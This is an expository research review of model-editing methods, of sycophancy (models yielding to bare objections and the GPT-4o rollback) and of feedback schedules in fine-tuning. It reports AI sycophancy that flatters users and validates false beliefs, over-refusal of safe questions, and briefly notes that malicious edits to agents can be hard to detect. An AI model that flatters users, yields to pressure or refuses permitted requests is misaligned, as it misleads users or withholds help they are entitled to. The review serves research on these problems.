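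Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the eventual collapse to a feedback loop. The norm of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the simple update above, edit n changes it as follows:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖v‖²) / ‖k‖²

Here v is the old value, and the norm grows whenever the new value is longer. In their measurements the new value was longer on average, and the gap widened as the weights grew. Larger weights therefore produce longer values, which enlarge the weights further. If each edit raised it by 0.5%, the squared norm would be about 7 times its original size after 400 edits and nearly 150 times after 1,000.

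*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that MEMIT increased the norms of the edited layers in Llama3-8B more than tenfold, while those of the other layers stayed the same. The norm never fell after an edit.

Collapse is easy to miss in CounterFact scores. After 20,877 MEMIT edits, Llama3-8B had an efficacy of 50.95% and a specificity of 49.05%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model's preference between two answers no longer depended on the prompt, but read separately they suggest that the method half works. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, efficacy was about 1%.

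### Steering edits away from protected knowledge

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop edits from affecting other facts at all. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, found the directions in which these keys have almost no component, and confined every edit to those directions. An edit doesn't change the value for a key that has no component in the edit's directions.

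Suppose keys have only two components and all the protected keys lie along the first. An ordinary edit on the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the value of the protected key (1, 0) by 0.6 of the edit's size. A projected edit uses only the second component, so it doesn't change the protected key's value, but it has to be 1.25 times as large to have the same effect on its target. For the key (0.98, 0.2), it would have to be five times as large. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that projection weakens edits whose keys overlap heavily with protected ones.

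After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy (how often the edits succeed) of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The model edited with AlphaEdit kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits. But its specificity (how often unrelated facts stay intact) had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits, even though Fang and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's projection leaves protected knowledge unchanged.

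The proof covers only the facts in the protected sample, and only if some directions are completely unused. According to *LOKI* (2026), there may be no such directions in practice, so the method treats the least-used ones as if they were unused. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that the resulting interference with protected facts accumulates over successive edits.

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Llama3-8B deteriorated after about 5,000. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its BoolQ score had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J held up better on general tests, but its efficacy fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and returned to 98% at 10,000. The researchers could not say whether that recovery was real. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2,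 perhaps because their layers are built differently.

### Methods that survive more edits

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether growing weights cause the damage by rescaling every new value to a typical length measured in the unedited model. The table shows how many edits Llama3-8B could take before its editing scores collapsed. The PRUNE and RECT methods restrain each update after computing it.

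| Method | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | more than 21,000 |

Growing weights therefore explain only part of the damage, since MEMIT still collapsed at 1,500 edits. A model can also avoid collapse and still be damaged. In the main test of rescaling, Llama3-8B had an efficacy of 98% after 20,877 edits, but its specificity had fallen from 90% to 60%.

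*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) keeps the norm of the weights from growing by multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix, which acts like a rotation and leaves the norm unchanged. It reports that models kept their general abilities after 4,000 edits.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of edits separately from their timing, which the experiments on refusal training did not do. MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits when they were used to edit Llama3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time. The model still worked after 10,000 edits when all of them were solved for together, so the number of edits alone can't explain the failure.

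They then showed that one-at-a-time editing need not do this damage. Solving for all the edits together changes the original weights W₀ by

Δ = B A⁻¹, where A = λ₁ Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂ K₀K₀ᵀ and B = λ₁ Σ (vᵢ* − W₀kᵢ) kᵢᵀ

The columns of K₀ are the protected keys, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making the edits and protecting other knowledge. Each new edit adds one term to each sum. If the method stores the sums and always measures the required change from the original weights, it reaches the same result whether the edits arrive together or one by one. The harm came from calculating each edit from weights that earlier edits had already changed. The two results match exactly only if the method edits a single layer or treats each layer separately.

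With this method, Qwen3-8B's efficacy on CounterFact fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and its MMLU score from 72.5% to 70.5%. But generalisation was only about 50% throughout. Locality fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, and without a figure for the unedited model, we can't tell from these numbers how much harm the first 1,000 edits did. A low locality score may not mean that editing did much damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that an unedited Llama-3-8B scored 35.7% on about half the prompts in a common measure of specificity, and zero on the rest.

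Early edits can even help later ones. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that take each new gradient, subtract a running average of past gradients, divide by their standard deviation, and compute the edit from the result. Subtracting the average removes the push that all edits share, like the one Chen and colleagues found among refusals, and keeps what is specific to each edit. The average becomes more accurate as edits accumulate. With these methods, the second half of a sequence went better if the model had already received the first half.

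When they removed this normalisation from their own method, StableEdit, the edits failed to take effect. The resulting Mistral-7B model had an efficacy of 39.13% and a specificity of 41.61%, almost exactly the same as the unedited model (39.14% and 41.62%). They call this a "dramatic collapse", but the comparison shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to work, not that normalisation prevents damage.

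### What the tests leave out

Ma, Chen and colleagues ran StableEdit for up to 2 million edits, but they tested general ability only up to 30,000 edits, using five language tasks. These tasks mostly involve classifying sentences or comparing pairs of them, so they are a poor test of over-refusal or the quality of longer answers.

Tests of the edits themselves are often too easy as well, because they use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of an answer and the model predicts the next one. If the new answer is "New York City", a model that would have started with "Los" still gets credit for "City". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method scored lower when the model had to continue from its own words, and that weaker methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that methods that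 do well with teacher forcing often degrade badly without it. Suresh and Hariharan saw incoherent text from models whose scores for efficacy, generalisation and specificity all matched the published figures.

### Keeping corrections outside the model

Another approach leaves the weights alone. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built SERAC, which stores each correction as text and decides for every new request whether one applies:

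1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the request falls within the scope of each stored correction.
2. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a second small model answers, using the request and that correction.
3. Otherwise the original model answers as before.

SERAC's classifier learns from both requests that a correction should affect and requests that it should not. The order of the corrections does not matter, because SERAC only adds them to a list.

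On a hard set of questions, with ten edits made at once, SERAC gave the right new answer 91% of the time and changed 2.8% of the answers it should have left alone. For MEND, which changes the model's weights, the figures were 48% and 26%. On an easier set, SERAC's performance barely dropped with 75 edits.

Overcorrection can still occur under this design if the classifier applies a correction to a request it shouldn't affect. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly excluded 99% of unrelated claims but only 71% of claims closely related to the correction. Storing more corrections can also increase the risk. If each one had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly capturing an unrelated request, 75 corrections would capture about 7% of such requests and 1,000 would capture about 63%. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that SERAC also cannot combine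 two relevant corrections, because it passes on only the closest match.

### Edits that reach too little

An edit can also fail to change other facts that follow from it. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of changing Alice's father in a model. Under the paper's rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, the model should now name the new father's wife as Alice's mother, but ordinary editing leaves the old mother in place. Even a reversed sentence can need its own edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate associations.

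*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, and found that editing methods often miss them. Newer methods still missed them when *SUIT* (2025) tested three on 100 single edits. Accuracy on facts that followed logically from the edit was 19% for MEMIT, 21% for AlphaEdit and 26% for SUIT's own method. All three scored zero on one kind of question that required two steps of reasoning. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows.

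These failures have much the same cause as the damage to neighbouring facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit to one fact carries over to another when the two have similar gradients, even if the facts are unrelated or contradict each other. A logical connection between two facts does not ensure that an edit to one carries over to the other. ROME, for example, records the key at the subject, so an edit about Tim Cook may have little overlap with a question that starts from Apple.

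A broader edit would therefore not necessarily reach the right facts. *ChainEdit* instead uses logical rules to work out what else should change, asks the model for missing details (such as the new father's spouse) and edits the related facts too. On RippleEdits, the best approach was to put the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights and lets the model reason from it.

### From facts to refusals

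The results on facts transfer only partly to behaviours such as refusal. The overlap calculation applies to any change in shared weights, and protecting old answers also helped C3PO limit the spread of feedback about style. But a factual edit has a definite subject whose key the method can find, while a rule against helping with violence covers many requests with no subject in common. CounterFact edits are also deliberately false, so they conflict with much of what the model has learned, whereas a correction to behaviour need not. Limits such as 400 or 4,000 edits are therefore a poor guide to how many refusal corrections a model can tolerate.

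The SERAC paper did test one kind of behaviour, the attitude a small chatbot expresses on a topic. Given a stored instruction to be positive about vaccines, for example, the chatbot spoke well of them, with no measurable change on other topics. But those other topics were not chosen to resemble the edited ones.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) measured over-refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat after editing selected parts of the model for safety. The paper compared the result with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs.

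| Version | Average safety | Refusal of hard OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering, medium strength | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steering, highest strength | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The selective edit made the model much safer than steering did, at about the same level of over-refusal. It still added 6.3 points of over-refusal, and this result comes from a single edit rather than a sequence. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) also edits the ethical conduct of AI agents, and warns that malicious edits can be hard to detect. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) patches the reward that a system learns from instead of the system itself.

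The closest test of a long sequence comes from Suresh and Hariharan, who ran XSTest on models as they edited facts. Llama3-8B's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply, so edits unrelated to safety eventually affected refusal. The score combines safe and unsafe prompts, so the model may have refused more harmless requests, answered more harmful ones, or both. The model's BoolQ score collapsed at about the same point, which makes a general breakdown a more likely explanation than increased caution.

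## Changing answers under pressure: whether training trades yielding for stubbornness

Developers train models not to give in when a user merely objects, but a model trained this way may also ignore good evidence. Earlier training probably caused much of the yielding that developers are trying to remove.

### Where yielding comes from

A base model has had only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned descendants, 13 versions in all, and found two tendencies with different origins. Every base model already favored an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and favored it more if the endorsement came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, base models mostly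 kept it, but every fine-tuned version dropped its answers more often than its base model did. Evidence on how often base models give in to such objections conflicts, since Yao and colleagues cite a study in which small base models gave up about half their answers when challenged.

How often a model yields depends on both how far an objection moves it and how firmly it held its answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a particular wrong answer 10%. The right answer leads by log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, so a user's claim that shifts the log-odds by 3 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer. If the probabilities start at 98% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6 and the same claim does not change the answer. A low yielding rate may therefore show only that a model is confident. Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes models hold their answers more firmly.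 But when an objection named another answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

One likely cause is that people prefer responses that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this preference reaches the model. If judges favour agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training against that reward makes agreement more common. Under RLHF with a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

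π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(b·r(y))

where π₀(y) is the original probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and b sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing responses score one point more than correcting ones and b is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, which raises the rate from 20% to about 40%. If correcting responses score one point more, the same training lowers the rate to about 8%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would end up below 3% even with the biased reward, so a model that is sure of the facts has some protection.

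To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts in which the user was wrong and generated, for each one, 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses, which optimises more strongly for the reward, made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

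Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty, one point in the example above, should be just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. They derived this remedy mathematically but did not train a model with it. It also requires a detector for when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

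Yielding can come from training data that contains no examples of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They tested it on 1,000 questions that it first answered correctly, using 11 differently worded objections. It abandoned 12% of its correct answers before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% afterwards.

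In nearly half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model yields 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on these pairs alone gave a yielding rate of 35%, and training on them with the chosen and rejected labels swapped gave 0.6%. The researchers repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models as writers. The log of the ratio of the two writers' yielding rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

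Only 11 conversations in the dataset included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving way to a wrong objection. Chosen responses also agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), so a preference for agreement in the labels doesn't explain the increase in yielding. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce yielding. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses produced less than half the increase, which suggests that the model learns mainly from the contrast between the writers of the chosen and rejected responses.

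More pairs produced more yielding, and it took at least 75,000 to reach the level of the full dataset. The same number of pairs with swapped labels had the opposite effect, so the direction of the change depended on the content of the pairs rather than their number. The rate of 0.6% isn't necessarily good, because Blank and colleagues did not measure updating.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a company having to undo sycophancy began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the harm, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

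The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". For example, if the main reward subtracts one point for agreeing with a false belief and users' ratings add three, the combined reward favours agreement once the ratings carry more than a quarter of the total weight.

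A thumbs-up is a single rating of a whole response, and it comes from the person whose belief is in question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias toward agreement is strongest under this arrangement, because a judge who shares the user's misconception will prefer the response that repeats it. They have not tested this. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

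OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem. Scores on the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

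OpenAI then adjusted ChatGPT's tone several times. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a still warmer model in November. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that in February 2026 the company gave a more measured tone to GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers without extended reasoning. When it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI said users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could safely answer and sounded "overly cautious or preachy". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* adds that the older model could make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

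This sequence is weak evidence of a series of overcorrections, despite resembling one. GPT-5 was a new model, so its formality need not have come from the effort to fix GPT-4o. A change of tone also doesn't show how a model handles objections, because warm and formal models can each yield or stand firm. Tone and yielding may still be connected, since Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models to be warmer increased sycophancy.

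### Training a model to resist pressure

In the sycophancy experiment where Llama-3.1-8B became more stubborn after training, Ma and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They took questions from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (little-known people and places), EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) and AQuA (algebra problems). Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned 17% of its correct answers on average, and the other three models abandoned 50% to 74%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading a reference note.

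The researchers trained each model with DPO in three ways. One set of preference pairs taught it to keep a correct answer under pressure, another taught it to adopt the right answer when given evidence, and a joint set combined the two. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER.

| Training | Pairs | Yielding rate | Updating rate, reference note | Updating rate, same note as the user's opinion |
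|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | 336 | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Update on evidence | 875 | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Joint | 1,211 | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training only on resistance removed roughly two-thirds of the model's original ability to correct itself from a reference note. Joint training on resistance and evidence pairs avoided that loss and kept four-fifths of the reduction in yielding. It used more than three times as many pairs, which should have made the model more stubborn if the number of corrections were the cause. The evidence pairs worked much as contrast examples do in refusal training, by showing the model when to change its answer.

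Training on resistance alone lowered yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, and in 9 of those 12 it also lowered at least one of the two updating rates. Training on evidence alone raised at least one updating rate in 13 combinations and increased yielding in 7 of those. Joint training improved all three rates in 9 of the 16 combinations, compared with 3 for resistance alone. With supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses instead of DPO, joint training improved all three rates in 9 combinations and resistance alone did so in 4.

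Counting trade-offs this way gives a tiny loss the same weight as a large one. Llama-3.1-8B counts as showing a trade-off on TruthfulQA because one updating rate fell by 3 points while the other rose by 0.1. The test set had only 120 questions, so a 3-point fall amounts to about two answers. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are harder to dismiss. But on PopQA, the same resistance training cut the model's yielding by 41.9 points and raised both updating rates by about 10 points, so the training did not always make the model more stubborn.

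Training a model not to yield under pressure can, but need not, make it stubborn, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model changes its answer whenever a message shifts the log-odds by more than the current answer's lead. The lead is 2, a bare objection shifts the log-odds by 3, and a good reference note shifts them by 4. If training raises the lead to 5, the model resists the objection but also rejects the note. If training instead reduces the objection's shift to 1 and leaves the lead at 2, the model resists the objection and still accepts the note. Training pairs that reward only keeping an answer are consistent with both changes. Adding pairs in which the model must accept a note rules out the larger lead.

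### Where joint training fails

Joint training left trade-offs in 7 of the 16 combinations. On AQuA, it made Llama-3.1-8B yield 11.1 points more often. Llama-3.2-3B updated its answers less often after a reference note, by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER and 17.7 points on AQuA.

Qwen3-8B had the worst results. Joint training increased its yielding on three of the four datasets, and training it only to resist pressure increased yielding on all four, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the model was hard to improve because it started with a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Its yielding rate was indeed low, but its average updating rate after a reference note was the lowest of the four models. It also had 1,006 resistance pairs, compared with 233 to 399 for the other models. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples lowered its yielding on three datasets, so the training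 method must be part of the explanation.

The researchers looked inside the models for a reason why yielding to an objection and updating on a reference note are hard to separate. They estimated how much each neuron and attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) contributed to the model's preference between the right and wrong answers in each case. On TruthfulQA, the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating had 32 to 45 in common, depending on the model, whereas two random sets of neurons would hardly ever overlap. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50.

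They also measured the average direction in which each kind of message moved the model's activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all models and datasets. Removing each direction's overlap with the other before steering the model helped a little. On TruthfulQA, the number of settings that raised both updating rates without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

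These measurements may exaggerate how much the behaviours have in common. For both behaviours, the researchers compared the model's state before and after a second message, so components that respond to any follow-up about the answer would appear in both sets. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have been a better baseline.

Models also appear to process different kinds of pressure differently. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of early attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that carry a user's stated opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly changed the model's accuracy when no opinion was present. A bare "Are you sure?" relied on different heads, which suppressed the original answer. Ma and colleagues' objection named a wrong answer, so it probably depended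 on the opinion-carrying heads. Disabling those heads might still make a model ignore a user who is right, since correct and false opinions reach the model in the same way.

### Teaching models to resist and accept persuasion

An experiment from 2024 had more success with joint training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated their examples from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

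1. The models answer a trivia question separately.
2. They argue for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes alternative replies under different instructions, such as to resist or to accept the other's argument, so the conversation branches.
3. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it.
4. When two alternative replies give different answers, the one with more points becomes the chosen response in a preference pair.

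Resistance examples were more common, so the researchers discarded some until there were equal numbers of both kinds. They then tested the trained models on new arguments. The model's current answer was right in half of these and wrong in the rest. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer.

| Training | Mistral-7B, starts right | Mistral-7B, starts wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, starts right | Llama-3.1-8B, starts wrong | Llama-3.1-70B, starts right | Llama-3.1-70B, starts wrong |
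|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Resist only | 65% | 22% | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Accept only | 21% | 63% | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 53% | 59% | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

After resistance training, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected fell by about 40 percentage points or more. Balanced training mostly avoided this loss, and in the two Llama models it also protected correct answers better than resistance training did. However, Mistral-7B corrected 59% of its wrong answers after balanced training, down from 66%, although Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that balanced training consistently improves models' ability both to correct wrong answers and to keep correct ones.

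Some of the damage to the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, came from refusals to answer questions, which it learned in some training runs with only resistance examples. Its average accuracy before any challenge fell from 73% to 44%, with very large differences between runs. After balanced training, its accuracy was 73% both before and after the user asked whether it was sure. Without either kind of training, its accuracy dropped from 73% to 40% after the same question.

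Of several features tested, two were enough to predict with 96% accuracy whether the trained Llama-3.1-8B would switch answers: the probability it assigned to its own answer and the probability it assigned to the alternative. Whether the alternative was correct added nothing significant to the prediction. Balanced training had taught the model to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This works well when the model judges plausibility well, but it will still adopt a false answer that it finds more plausible than its own.

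This method may have worked better than joint training did for Ma and colleagues partly because of the form of the examples. In the 2024 experiment, good and bad persuasion both came as arguments from another model, so the wording offered few clues about which was which, and the trained model had to compare the answers themselves. In Ma and colleagues' examples, the model kept its answer after a bare objection and changed it after reference notes, so it could partly learn when to change from the format of the message. However, the tests also differed, and nobody has compared the two sets of examples under the same conditions.

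Training can also reduce yielding without any examples of the right answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question many times and predict how its other answers would split. An answer is rewarded if it is more common than predicted and penalised if it is less common. If 60% of the answers are "true" but the average prediction was 50%, each "true" earns log(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, and each "false" earns log(0.4/0.5), about −0.22. A second part of the reward favours accurate predictions. Training lowered the rate of answer changes under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Neither figure shows whether the model became less willing to accept a correction.

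### Longer replies and the break-even rule

The apparent trade-off also depends on how long a reply the model may write before it gives its final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models wrote a reply of limited length and chose again. The updating rate in the table counts corrections made after this objection, which offers no new evidence. ARC is a set of school science questions.

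| Model and test | Reply limit in tokens | Accuracy before | Yielding rate | Updating rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
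| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Longer replies did not make the models yield less. Qwen3-4B abandoned more correct answers on MMLU when it could write longer replies, but it also corrected far more wrong ones. The gains with full replies were statistically significant for the Qwen models but not for OLMo-2-7B.

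Whether an objection helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the updating rate and k the yielding rate, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

Objections raise accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of correct answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with full replies on MMLU, c is 43.2% and k is 13.6%, so the break-even accuracy is 43.2/56.8, or about 76%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model first answered 660 correctly and 340 incorrectly. After objections, it abandoned about 90 correct answers and corrected about 147 wrong ones, for a net gain of 57. With short replies, the break-even accuracy is 12.3/20.7, or about 59%. The model's initial accuracy was above that, so objections led to a small net loss of correct answers.

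The rule also explains the one negative estimate with full replies. On ARC, OLMo-2-7B started at 76.6% accuracy, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

### Why short replies exaggerate the trade-off

A model limited to 96 tokens often cannot finish checking its answer, so whether it changes the answer may depend mostly on a general readiness to change. To test this, Lee trained a simple classifier on the activations of models that had first answered wrongly, to predict which answers they would keep and which they would correct. Lee then applied the classifier to questions that the models had first answered correctly. If one tendency drives both kinds of change, the classifier should also predict which correct answers the models will abandon.

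With short replies, the classifier ranked an answer that Qwen3-4B abandoned above one it kept 59% to 67% of the time, depending on the layer, where guessing would give 50%. With 1,024 tokens for the reply, the figure was 41% to 49%. Lee recorded the activations before the reply began, so they were the same in both conditions, and the difference must come from what the model wrote next. In all three models tested this way, the classifier improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone only when replies were short.

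Steering Qwen3-4B eliminated yielding, which had been 6.1%, but also cut the updating rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee ran this test with no written reply, the condition most likely to link the two behaviours. Ma and colleagues also scored the possible answers directly in their steering and internal measurements, so their results may overstate the connection for the same reason.

Lee's results don't overturn the training results, because Lee trained none of the models to resist pressure, and correcting an answer after a bare objection is different from accepting a reference note. A longer reply might not help a model that has learned to defend its first answer, since it could fill the extra space with arguments for that answer.

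Uncertainty also can't explain all the yielding in full replies. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability. Researchers can't judge yielding by a model's conciliatory wording either. OLMo-2-7B opened 80% of its full replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. A system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, although Lee tried it only with short replies.

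All of Lee's models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, as did those of Ma and colleagues. The balanced training of Llama-3.1-70B suggests that a larger model can learn both to resist and to update, but that model dates from 2024. A more capable model has less to gain from reconsidering. At 95% initial accuracy, an objection lowers accuracy unless the updating rate is at least 19 times the yielding rate. Developers of strong models therefore have good reason to reduce yielding, but they need to measure updating separately, because a model with so few wrong answers could lose most of its ability to correct them with little change in its overall score.

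## Whether less or gradually withdrawn feedback helps language models

On average, people seem to lose little when a coach skips some of the feedback, and they may even learn slightly more. Correcting a language model less often, or often at first and then less, might not have the same effect, because people and models learn from practice differently. The model experiments most similar to the human ones vary hints, not corrections.

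### How practice differs for people and models

A golfer who is not told the result of a putt can still learn from it by watching the ball and feeling the stroke. A model in ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn from an unscored attempt, because its parameters change only when the algorithm computes a loss or a reward.

Skipping feedback therefore usually means less training. In the three-weight refusal model, skipping half of the 200 corrections would leave refusal at 7% instead of 36% for the harmful request, and at 5% instead of 20% for the Python question. Rewards based on the model's own answers, like those Mytsyk and colleagues used, are an exception because they let a model learn from attempts that no outside judge has scored.

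A person can also come to rely on feedback, because they hear the result of one attempt before making the next. But a model's input doesn't normally include its rewards, which the training algorithm uses only to adjust the parameters. Ending the feedback therefore doesn't change the model's task the way it changes the task of a person who has always heard their results.

For the same reason, ordinary tests of a trained model are already retention tests. Studies of people sometimes don't include a retention test. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), people doing assembly work scored 0.42 points higher on the study's own scale of movement quality with full guidance than with none. The study did not measure retention, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the guidance hypothesis.

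The dart calculation applies more closely to language models. A model's learning rate is similar to the fraction of each error that the thrower corrects, and a high rate makes the model react more to noise in individual examples. Developers usually average several examples before each update, much as summary feedback combines several attempts. They also often lower the learning rate as training goes on, which makes the corrections smaller but no less frequent.

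### Hints that disappear after training

A hint that appears in the prompt during training and is absent in use is a closer parallel to a coach's guidance, because a model can read it and come to depend on it. Researchers mostly use such hints when training models on hard problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage:

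advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per group and a 1% chance of success on each, only 8% of groups contain both successes and failures. If a hint raises the chance of success to 30%, 94% of groups contain both.

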